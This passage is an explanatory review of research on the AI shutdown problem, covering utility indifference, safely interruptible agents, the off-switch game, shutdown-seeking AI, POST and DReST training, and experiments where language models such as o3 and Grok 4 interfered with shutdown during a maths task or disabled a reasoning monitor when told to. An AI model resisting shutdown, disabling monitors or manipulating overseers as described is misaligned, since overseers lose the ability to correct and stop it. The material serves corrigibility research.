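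The proof that the agent is corrigible also needs several assumptions:

- The agent can always keep its reward function intact without giving up any reward.
- The reward depends on what happens in the world, not on which of the reward functions the agent is running.
- The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever of those functions the agent is running.

Holtman illustrates the first with a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the cat has to offer 5,006 cars. If the penalty were very high, the agent might divert resources to guarding its reward function against meteorites, or give in to anyone who made even a barely credible threat to alter it.

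Disabling the button must also lower the agent's utility. In the simulations, when disabling the button left production unchanged, the agent was indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone. When disabling it raised production by 1%, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it. If maintaining the button lowers the robot's utility by 0.1, the robot likewise gains by neglecting it. The rule that protects the relay doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether the robot could stop after a press, not whether a press would reach it.

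Holtman suggests a better shutdown button, in which an operations centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue and the agent treats silence as a button press. If the agent neglects its receiver, it stops. To disable the button, it would have to forge the messages or attack the centre, and the developer can make both difficult.

### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

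Indifference in this form requires an agent that calculates expected utilities. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to keep an agent that learns by trial and error from learning to avoid interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This reduces the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to prioritise the boxes outside.

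Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The operator's signal forces the agent to follow another rule, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. A learning agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

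Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, differ on this point. Both keep a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every step, they update the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward received and an estimate for the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in that state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

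Suppose the delivery robot enters a corridor where driving on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and the operator forces it to stop three times in ten. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, because driving on is still the best action there. Sarsa values it at 7, because it averages over what the robot actually does, including the forced stops. If disabling the button is worth 9, a robot trained with Sarsa learns to disable it and one trained with Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, so that its update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

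The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually fades and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. Constant interruptions could prevent it from trying everything, so it has to ignore some of the button presses that interrupt it while it learns. The chance that it obeys a press slowly rises towards certainty. Under one schedule that the proof allows, it would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

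*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee depends on the algorithm and holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover deployed agents in general. Orseau and Armstrong themselves didn't know whether methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safe, and developers commonly train language models with such methods. They also left open how to handle scheduled interruptions. If the operator stops a robot at two every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand rather than resist or ignore the schedule, but an agent that learns to act as if no interruption will come has no reason to prepare.

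### Whether the operator knows when to press

Even a robot that always obeys can be dangerous if the operator doesn't know that something is wrong. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stronger standard called shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human asks for shutdown, the agent and any helpers it has created shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue. The agent has to make sure that this is so.
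- Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. If the delivery robot has taken over the building's fire alarms, a well-informed operator may decide not to press the button, so the robot avoids shutdown without disobeying anyone. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is at least as good for the human, on average, as the neutral baseline. The conditions still allow some manipulation. An agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, and a vigilant human would still let it continue if the total effect was good.

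Utility indifference gives only a weaker form of obedience, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually arise but might disobey in situations that don't. Even that requires strong assumptions. Removing the agent's interest in the button must be enough to keep the human vigilant, and shutdown must always be harmless. The agent must also remain able to obey, regardless of its earlier actions, and a robot that has let its relay break does not meet this condition.

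An improved version called causal indifference removes this last assumption. The agent scores each policy in two imagined cases, one in which someone makes the human refrain from requesting shutdown and one in which someone makes the human request it, and chooses the policy with the highest total. It ignores any influence its actions have on the request. For the delivery robot, maintaining the relay scores 9.9 + 0 and letting it break scores 10 − 1,000, so the robot maintains the relay. The mechanical arm no longer helps, because imagining that nobody presses the button doesn't make the coin more likely to land heads.

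However, an agent that ignores its influence on the request has no incentive to inform the person making it. If the delivery robot sees a child around the corner, it gains nothing by either reporting the child to the operator or hiding the child's presence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) goes further and drops the requirement that an agent never cause shutdown requests, because encouraging one may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. On that view, a safe agent should have a motive to encourage shutdown in such cases, and indifference removes it.

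Carey and Everitt propose imposing the three conditions directly as constraints on the task. This works by definition if any policy can satisfy them, but vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human, and a developer who could specify that would have much less need for a stop button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans or favouring easily reversed actions. It is an open question whether these are close enough, since the conditions require certainty.

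### A free option to refuse

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent the power to refuse shutdown. The method turns almost any goal into a version that accepts shutdown and other changes to the goal, as long as they come through channels that the developer has designated. It has four steps:

1. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any command that arrives. Refusing costs nothing.
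2. For each action, a model predicts the total future reward under the original goal if the agent refuses.
3. That prediction becomes the agent's reward for the action, whether it accepts or refuses. The agent cares only about this immediate reward and receives it as soon as it has chosen, before the action takes effect.
4. The agent gets a small bonus for accepting.

With a bonus of 1, the delivery robot's choices look like this:

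| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept | 7 | 11 |
| Disable the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the robot would refuse to stop, but it would leave the button alone because it could refuse freely and disabling the button would waste effort. The bonus then makes accepting a shutdown request better than refusing. The robot has no reason to seek a shutdown, because it receives the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks.

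The transformation also avoids the coin trick. An agent that refuses to be shut down still gets 0 when the coin lands tails, so the arm adds nothing to the predicted reward. And because the agent receives its reward before it acts, it can't raise that reward by rewriting its own goal. Hudson proves that, up to the first request for a change, the transformed agent performs as well under the original goal as before. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal.

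But the transformation doesn't solve the upkeep problem. The robot's reward depends on the predicted value of each action if it refuses every command, which is 9.9 for maintaining the relay and 10 for letting it break. It would therefore let the relay break and still count as corrigible by Hudson's definition, which concerns only whether the prospect of a change affects what the agent does. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the developer has to make disrupting the channels at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent.

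Hudson extends the method to successors, the agents that an agent creates, in two ways. First, the agent can also refuse commands sent to its successors, which removes its reason to prefer disobedient ones. Second, it receives a penalty for creating a disobedient successor that is larger than anything it could gain by any choice of action. This penalty assumes a known list of the actions that create disobedient successors. Hudson suggests that, for now, training neural networks on untransformed goals could serve as an approximation of the list. The extension therefore depends on a penalty whose definition may have gaps, as penalties for tampering do.

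### Tests of the transformation

Hudson first tested the method in a version of the warehouse grid with two interruption cells, one designated and one not. Each shut the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to turn that cell off. The intended behaviour was to turn off only the undesignated cell and accept a shutdown from the other. These are the results for 64 training runs of each kind, starting with both cells active:

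| Training method | Accepted a designated shutdown | Turned off the designated cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for accepting shutdown | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown almost every time the signal came. Many of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to turn the signal off instead, so forcing an agent to obey a command doesn't remove its incentive to avoid receiving it.

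The comparison with rewards for accepting shutdown is less convincing. The large reward for accepting was 128, and reaching the goal gave only 32, so an agent that had learned its rewards well would have accepted shutdown. Every agent had begun by practising routes on which it refused shutdown, and the agents offered the large reward had probably not trained long enough to unlearn refusing.

In a second game, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a command to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted between 95% and 98% of these commands, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting did nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, accepting 96%, but accepted only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse the commands learned to avoid supervised fruit.

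Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. The models were given programming tests they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When told to avoid getting caught and given a command that disabled the monitor, they used the command on 73% of the problems. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but the models cheated about as often as before.

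This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The test shows only that the models followed that instruction. Hudson leaves it to future experiments to test how a model would behave after training on transformed rewards.

Training would also be harder than writing a prompt. To predict what would happen if it refused, the agent needs experience of refusing, so developers would have to let it resist some shutdowns. One critic of an early version objected that this seems feasible only in simulation, and doubted that the method would transfer easily from algorithms that estimate the value of each action to methods that adjust a language model's policy directly. Hudson's design gives the network a second output that predicts the value of each action and supplies the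 reward for training the policy. An error in those predictions could make a harmful action look valuable, and the policy would then learn to favour it.

Another objection is that trained systems may not pursue their reward at all, as Turner argued. Hudson replies that the training should still work by reinforcement, because accepting a command always brings more reward than refusing it, and trying to avoid one never increases reward. That would give the delivery robot a habit of accepting shutdown even if none of its goals required it. A habit formed on ordinary trips might not hold in a situation unlike any in training, and the proofs don't cover that case because they concern agents that maximise the transformed reward.

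## Making shutdown part of what the AI wants

An AI that is indifferent to its stop button has no reason to maintain it, which is why the delivery robot let its relay wear out. Some researchers would instead give the AI a goal that leads it to keep the button working. Yudkowsky starts from what he calls the non-adversarial principle, that developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. He says that whenever they propose a safety measure, they should ask how to keep the measure from turning the AI against them.

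Yudkowsky thinks developers who want to confine an AI to a sealed computer, or "box", should first consider how to build an AI that cares only about what is inside the box, rather than how many metres of concrete to put around it. A more ambitious approach is to build an AI that wants to be in the box and would try to get back in if it found itself outside. He would do that only if he were very sure of the consequences, because such an AI might create a superintelligence outside the box to make sure it stayed inside.

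The reward for keeping a safety measure also has to be large enough relative to the AI's other rewards. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates an idea of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, with a "mother" that supervises a "child" agent. The child gets a reward for care as well as a reward of its own, and it can switch the mother off to stop her interrupting it. It keeps her on only if the reward for care is at least about 82% of its own reward per step. When its own reward was high, the child often switched her off under some training arrangements and almost never under others. A developer who relies on such a reward may have to raise it whenever the AI's other rewards rise, as with a penalty for tampering.

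### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* gives its robot a single goal instead of setting one reward against another. The goal is to do what is best for a human, but the robot doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a short cut through a hospital ward. It thinks the short cut is worth 10 to the operator with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that the operator knows which value is correct.

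- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the operator would prevent the bad outcome. The paper proves that waiting is never the worse choice if the operator always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

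This result depends on the operator's judgement. If the operator pressed the button at random three times in ten, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the robot would do better to act at once. The robot that compared 9 with 7 modelled its operator this way, as a chance event that sometimes prevented a delivery.

Operators also make mistakes. Suppose the robot is now 95% confident that the short cut is good, and the operator makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

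- Act at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9
- Wait for the operator: 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 8.5

The robot now goes ahead without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting waits for the operator only if the operator is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% confident waits if the operator errs less than 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, it waits only if the operator errs less than 5% of the time.

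This is sometimes the right behaviour. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot does the same calculation when its confidence is misplaced.

The paper also models a human who errs more often when less is at stake. An operator who errs 10% of the time when the gain or loss is 10 would err about 39% of the time when it is 2. A robot more than about 61% confident would then make the smaller decisions alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine what the robot does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, as the 95% case shows.

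This kind of deference also tends to fade as the robot learns what people want, because it becomes more certain and gains less by waiting. Losing that deference would be harmless if the robot had learned correctly, but the operator most needs the switch when the robot has learned the wrong thing.

### When the robot starts from a mistake

A robot's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before it has any evidence. Suppose the short cut is good 60% of the time, but a programmer has given the robot a prior of 99.9%. The operator, who is wrong only 1% of the time, orders it to stop. With the correct prior, the robot would conclude that the short cut had only a 1.5% chance of being good. With the mistaken prior, it still puts the chance at 91% after taking the order into account, so it concludes that the operator probably made an error and drives on.

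*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a fault in the reward function can have the same effect. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI learns what a person values while trying to help them. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code that turns the −50 into 54.

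A robot without the fault follows the human's advice, because it learns from the advice whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action and shutting down, which is worth 0, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which reduces the average by 2.5. The robot can never earn more than 2, so the human would do better not to use it.

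Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and stop any robot that starts on the risky one. This gives an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so the human gains nothing from them. A simple form of utility indifference succeeds if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains a little by avoiding it, for example by using the button's parts for something else.

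Carey adds that a mistaken prior can cause the same problems. A stop button is for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior and a correct reward function. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that relies on less, such as a small module whose code the developers have verified. This is a strong argument against relying on the off-switch game alone. But a separate module puts the shutdown mechanism outside the robot's goal again, which gives a faulty robot a reason to look for a way around it.

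### An AI that wants to be switched off

A developer could make shutdown the AI's goal and so avoid having to specify what people value. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter discussed agents of this kind in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson later developed the idea in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. Such an AI does useful work only because it can't yet shut itself down, or because people have promised to shut it down in return.

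*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal is to be helpful. The paper compares this design to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (sealed computing environments), with a simple shutdown button in the space between them. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can break out of the inner sandbox and reach the button.

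Developers worried about manipulation can add puzzles about what other people believe, and solving one opens the inner sandbox. If they are worried about internet access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI normally has a reason to avoid a tripwire, but this one would try to set it off.

The obvious objection is that the AI might provoke people into stopping it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) warns that the AI might behave badly on purpose, or do serious harm to make sure that nobody could ever turn it back on. Conitzer similarly worries that the AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or release other AIs to check that it had really stopped.

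Conitzer's answer is to make a harmless shutdown much easier than a harmful one. The button is close and works fast, and the developers tell the AI that they prefer this route. An AI that could manipulate people dangerously could presumably also persuade one of them to open a web page. If it couldn't, the developers have made the inner sandbox too strong and should add another way out. Conitzer admits the developers may not get all these judgements right.

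These replies work better for powerful AIs than for weak ones. A delivery robot that can't solve any of the puzzles can still get itself switched off by parking across a fire exit. The developer could promise shutdown only in return for good work, but the robot would still have a reason to block the exit unless the operator refused to switch off a misbehaving robot.

Conitzer also considers giving a robot the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, so that no other kind of shutdown counts. The robot would then gain nothing by provoking the operator. But it would have a reason to avoid the operator's own switch, because being switched off that way would prevent it from achieving its main goal.

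The AI might also waste time looking for a way to switch itself off. Conitzer thinks developers can arrange the task so that the AI does best by soon giving up and getting on with its work. It could be worse if the AI succeeded after a long time, because people might have come to depend on it by then. The puzzles should therefore be ones that an AI solves immediately or not at all.

Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI under this scheme, given four assumptions:

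- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof follows easily from the assumptions, which are demanding. An AI that has learned to complete every objective might put off its shutdown until it had finished the secondary objective. Developers might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, which would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. Conitzer presents the scheme as an addition to other safety techniques.

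### Preferences that ignore how long the AI runs

An ordinary agent prefers to keep running, while a shutdown-seeking agent prefers to stop. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent balanced between the two is hard to build. His theorem concerns an agent that can press its stop button, prevent a press or leave the button alone. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. If the agent expects to do better without a press, it prevents one, and if it expects to do better after a press, it causes one. It has no incentive to do either only if it expects to do exactly as well with a press as without one, so a single extra parcel in the day's work would give it a reason to interfere.

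Thornley avoids this result by dropping the assumption that preferences are complete. Completeness means, roughly, that even a tiny improvement to one option breaks a tie. People's preferences often don't work that way. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. In the online essay *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed training AI agents to have gaps like this in their preferences.

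*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this two-part condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does up to its shutdown.

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

A delivery robot of this kind prefers delivering five parcels in a day to delivering four, but it has no preference between delivering five in a day and 500 in a month. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the robot has a preference if it always picks the same option and lacks one if it picks at random.

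Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind wouldn't give anything up to change the odds of how long it runs, so it wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. No choice in the real world fixes how long an agent will run. A robot that resists may still stop early, and one that cooperates may keep running because the operator forgets to press the button. The robot is therefore choosing between gambles that include all the same lengths, and resisting changes only the odds of each. Similarly, a customer who is happy with any flavour on a wheel of ice creams has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the spin.

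In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it stops early or late, so it allows shutdown. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

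The agent's other goals can therefore be bad, as the paperclip agent's are, without making it resist shutdown. Thornley also thinks POST is easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because trainers can measure the length of a run without judging what people want, whereas what counts as resistance depends partly on people's wishes. For example, a robot that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by pleasing its user is not.

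Another objection is that traders can exploit agents with incomplete preferences by leading them through a series of swaps until they pay for something they could have had for free. An agent might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, which would remove that reason for changing its preferences.

The argument for shutdown also works only if resisting leaves the agent with less of what it wants. If the delivery robot saves time by cornering so tightly that it knocks its button loose, it delivers more parcels in a day of any given length, so POST gives it no reason to slow down. POST also gives it no reason to maintain its relay. Thornley and colleagues criticise utility indifference for the same gap, but Thornley's proposal addresses only resistance to shutdown, not the repair of safety measures.

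### A reward for varying the length

To train POST, Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent plays a small game many times in a row. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the game. The reward for collecting coins in each run is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collected, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. i is the run's number in the series, and a is the number of earlier runs of the same length. k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

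Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent has chosen the long run in all ten runs so far, another perfect long run earns 0.59, while a perfect short run earns 1.69.

The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random. Over two perfect runs, always choosing the same length earns 1.949, while tossing a coin earns 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of two or more runs, a policy that maximises this reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

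DReST scores the safety property itself, so the property is part of the objective, just as a penalty for tampering would be. The agent has less to exploit, because the developer can observe the length of a run directly. But an agent that could remember its earlier runs could alternate between short and long ones, and would earn 2.054 over two runs instead of 2.001. Training would then reward it for using any clue about its earlier runs, and its choice of length would no longer be random. The developer therefore has to keep such clues out of the training environment, which is easy in a small grid but may be hard for an agent that writes files and uses the internet.

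The developer also has to estimate m, and in complicated tasks nobody may know the most that an agent could achieve. Thornley and colleagues tested this by leaving m out and varying the value of one of two coins. The agents' choices remained fairly random when that coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. Choices counted as fairly random if they scored above 0.5 on a measure that runs from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split). A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time.

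### What trained agents did

Thornley and colleagues call this measure neutrality. They also measured usefulness, the share of the available coins an agent collects in runs of the length it has chosen. In their main test, simple agents trained on a single grid with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, while those trained with DReST scored 0.99 and 0.90.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on new grids. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of a similar game.

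| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The DReST agents were more useful on new grids than agents trained on the ordinary reward, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary-reward agents had done better on the training grids, so random choice may have kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts. The language model trained with DReST chose the delay button in 436 of 1,000 test questions, while the version trained on the ordinary reward chose it every time. The test questions had the same form as the training questions but with more valuable coins, so the results are little guide to how the model would behave in a different kind of task.

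Cullen and colleagues also asked the language models to choose between keeping human oversight and influencing an overseer to earn more. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. That is a large reduction, but 47% is about what a model choosing at random would do. Thornley's theory makes the stronger prediction that an agent facing uncertain outcomes will reliably allow shutdown whenever resisting has a downside. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on POST produces that behaviour.

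### What neutrality gives up

David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can easily reach a coin worth 2, but can reach a coin worth 4 only by delaying shutdown. An ordinary agent always gets 4, but a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

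Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Thornley considers similar cases and replies that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, as the taxpayer prefers to stay out of jail. A POST agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

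That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent's owner may still lose out. The loss in the coin game is a poor guide to the loss in real use, where the agent would not choose lengths at random. Thornley expects it to pursue its goals about as well as an agent that is certain it can't affect its own shutdown. If so, it would do worse mainly on tasks that require it to keep itself running. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot might not recharge. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

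Thorstad also questions whether such a sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives an agent new evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. If the agent cares at all about people's wishes, it may then prefer to stop.

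This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it needs the same assumptions. Carey's faulty robot also hears the order to stop, and ignores it. Thornley and colleagues intend POST as a second line of defence for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so relying on those goals would be circular. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent can still care enough about people not to cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is plausible for many agents, but the developer would have to know which ones.

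Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad objects that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. If agents generalise this way, ordinary training with plenty of shutdown requests might work better than the theorem suggests.

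### A good goal and the people who can overrule it

*The Veto Variable*, by Aaron Kingsley Clark, considers an AI whose goal really is human welfare. Such an AI would have no reason to get rid of people, since nobody would be left to benefit. But it could still have a reason to make sure they never overrule it.

Clark's argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. For that agent, a possible override is only an expected loss, equal to the chance that people intervene multiplied by the loss if they do. For the delivery robot, this expected loss is 3. The agent can reduce it by disabling a switch, persuading its overseers not to intervene, or making itself indispensable. In the last two cases, people would keep the formal power to stop the agent but would never use it.

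Clark argues that a welfare goal may not deter such manipulation, even if it counts the manipulation as a harm, because the people who can overrule an AI are usually a tiny fraction of those it serves. Suppose an AI maximises the total welfare of a million people, and 100 of them oversee it. Even if manipulating those 100 destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.01%. The AI would gain from manipulating them if the resulting drop in interventions raised the total by more than that.

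The argument has limits, most of which Clark states. Once overseers rarely intervene, the AI has little to gain from manipulating them. If the chance of an override is 1%, the robot's expected loss from overrides falls to 0.1, and manipulation that would lose the robot more than that isn't worthwhile. The calculation also changes if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone loses something when an AI captures its overseers. Clark shows only that the incentive exists, which is not enough to predict that an AI will act on it.

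The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because that agent has a reason to keep them independent. It can be certain of its goal as long as it doubts its own competence. This is a more robust reason to defer than uncertainty about values alone, since a robot could know exactly what its operator wants and still fail to see a child around the corner. But this reason can disappear in the same way, if the agent underestimates how often it makes mistakes.

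Clark makes another exception for Thornley's agents, because the argument assumes complete preferences. That exception is less secure when overseers want to change an agent's goal instead of stopping it. If the operator reprograms the delivery robot at noon to collect bottles, the robot may deliver fewer parcels than it would have without the change, even if it runs for the same length of time. POST allows the robot to prefer the day with more deliveries, so it may resist the change. The operator could avoid this by reprogramming the robot while it is shut down, provided that the robot doesn't care what happens after shutdown.

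## How language models respond to shutdown during a task

The delivery robot that compares 9 with 7 resists its stop button only because it has work left to do. If a language model behaves as though it had a single task reward, it should resist shutdown when stopping would leave its task unfinished, and comply when the task is done or no longer wanted. Developers train language models on many rewards, and the models may not aim at any of them. Experiments can therefore test whether models behave this way, but not whether a task reward is the cause.

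### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

The best-known test is from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a paper by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group. A model works through a short series of arithmetic problems in a simulated computer and submits its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down. The model can let the machine shut down and leave the task unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown.

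Palisade tested models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, most allowed shutdown, but o3 and Grok 4 resisted even after the researchers clarified the instructions. Models resisted more often when they learned that they would never run again. In the strictest wording, allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. This lowered resistance in most models, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%.

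Models also resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually intend the opposite, since the system prompt is supposed to take priority. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini interfered in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, found a rate of about 15% in 100 runs. With rewritten instructions that clearly ranked shutdown above the maths, it found no interference in another 100 runs, although a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

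The rewritten instructions came from a team at Google DeepMind, which had run a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition. The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini went straight on to the shutdown, so even an attempt to submit answers early counted as non-compliance. Gemini complied in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, in 84% when told to allow it, and in 100% when told that shutdown took precedence over everything else. It still complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it. Under the original instructions, it complied every time if the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers.

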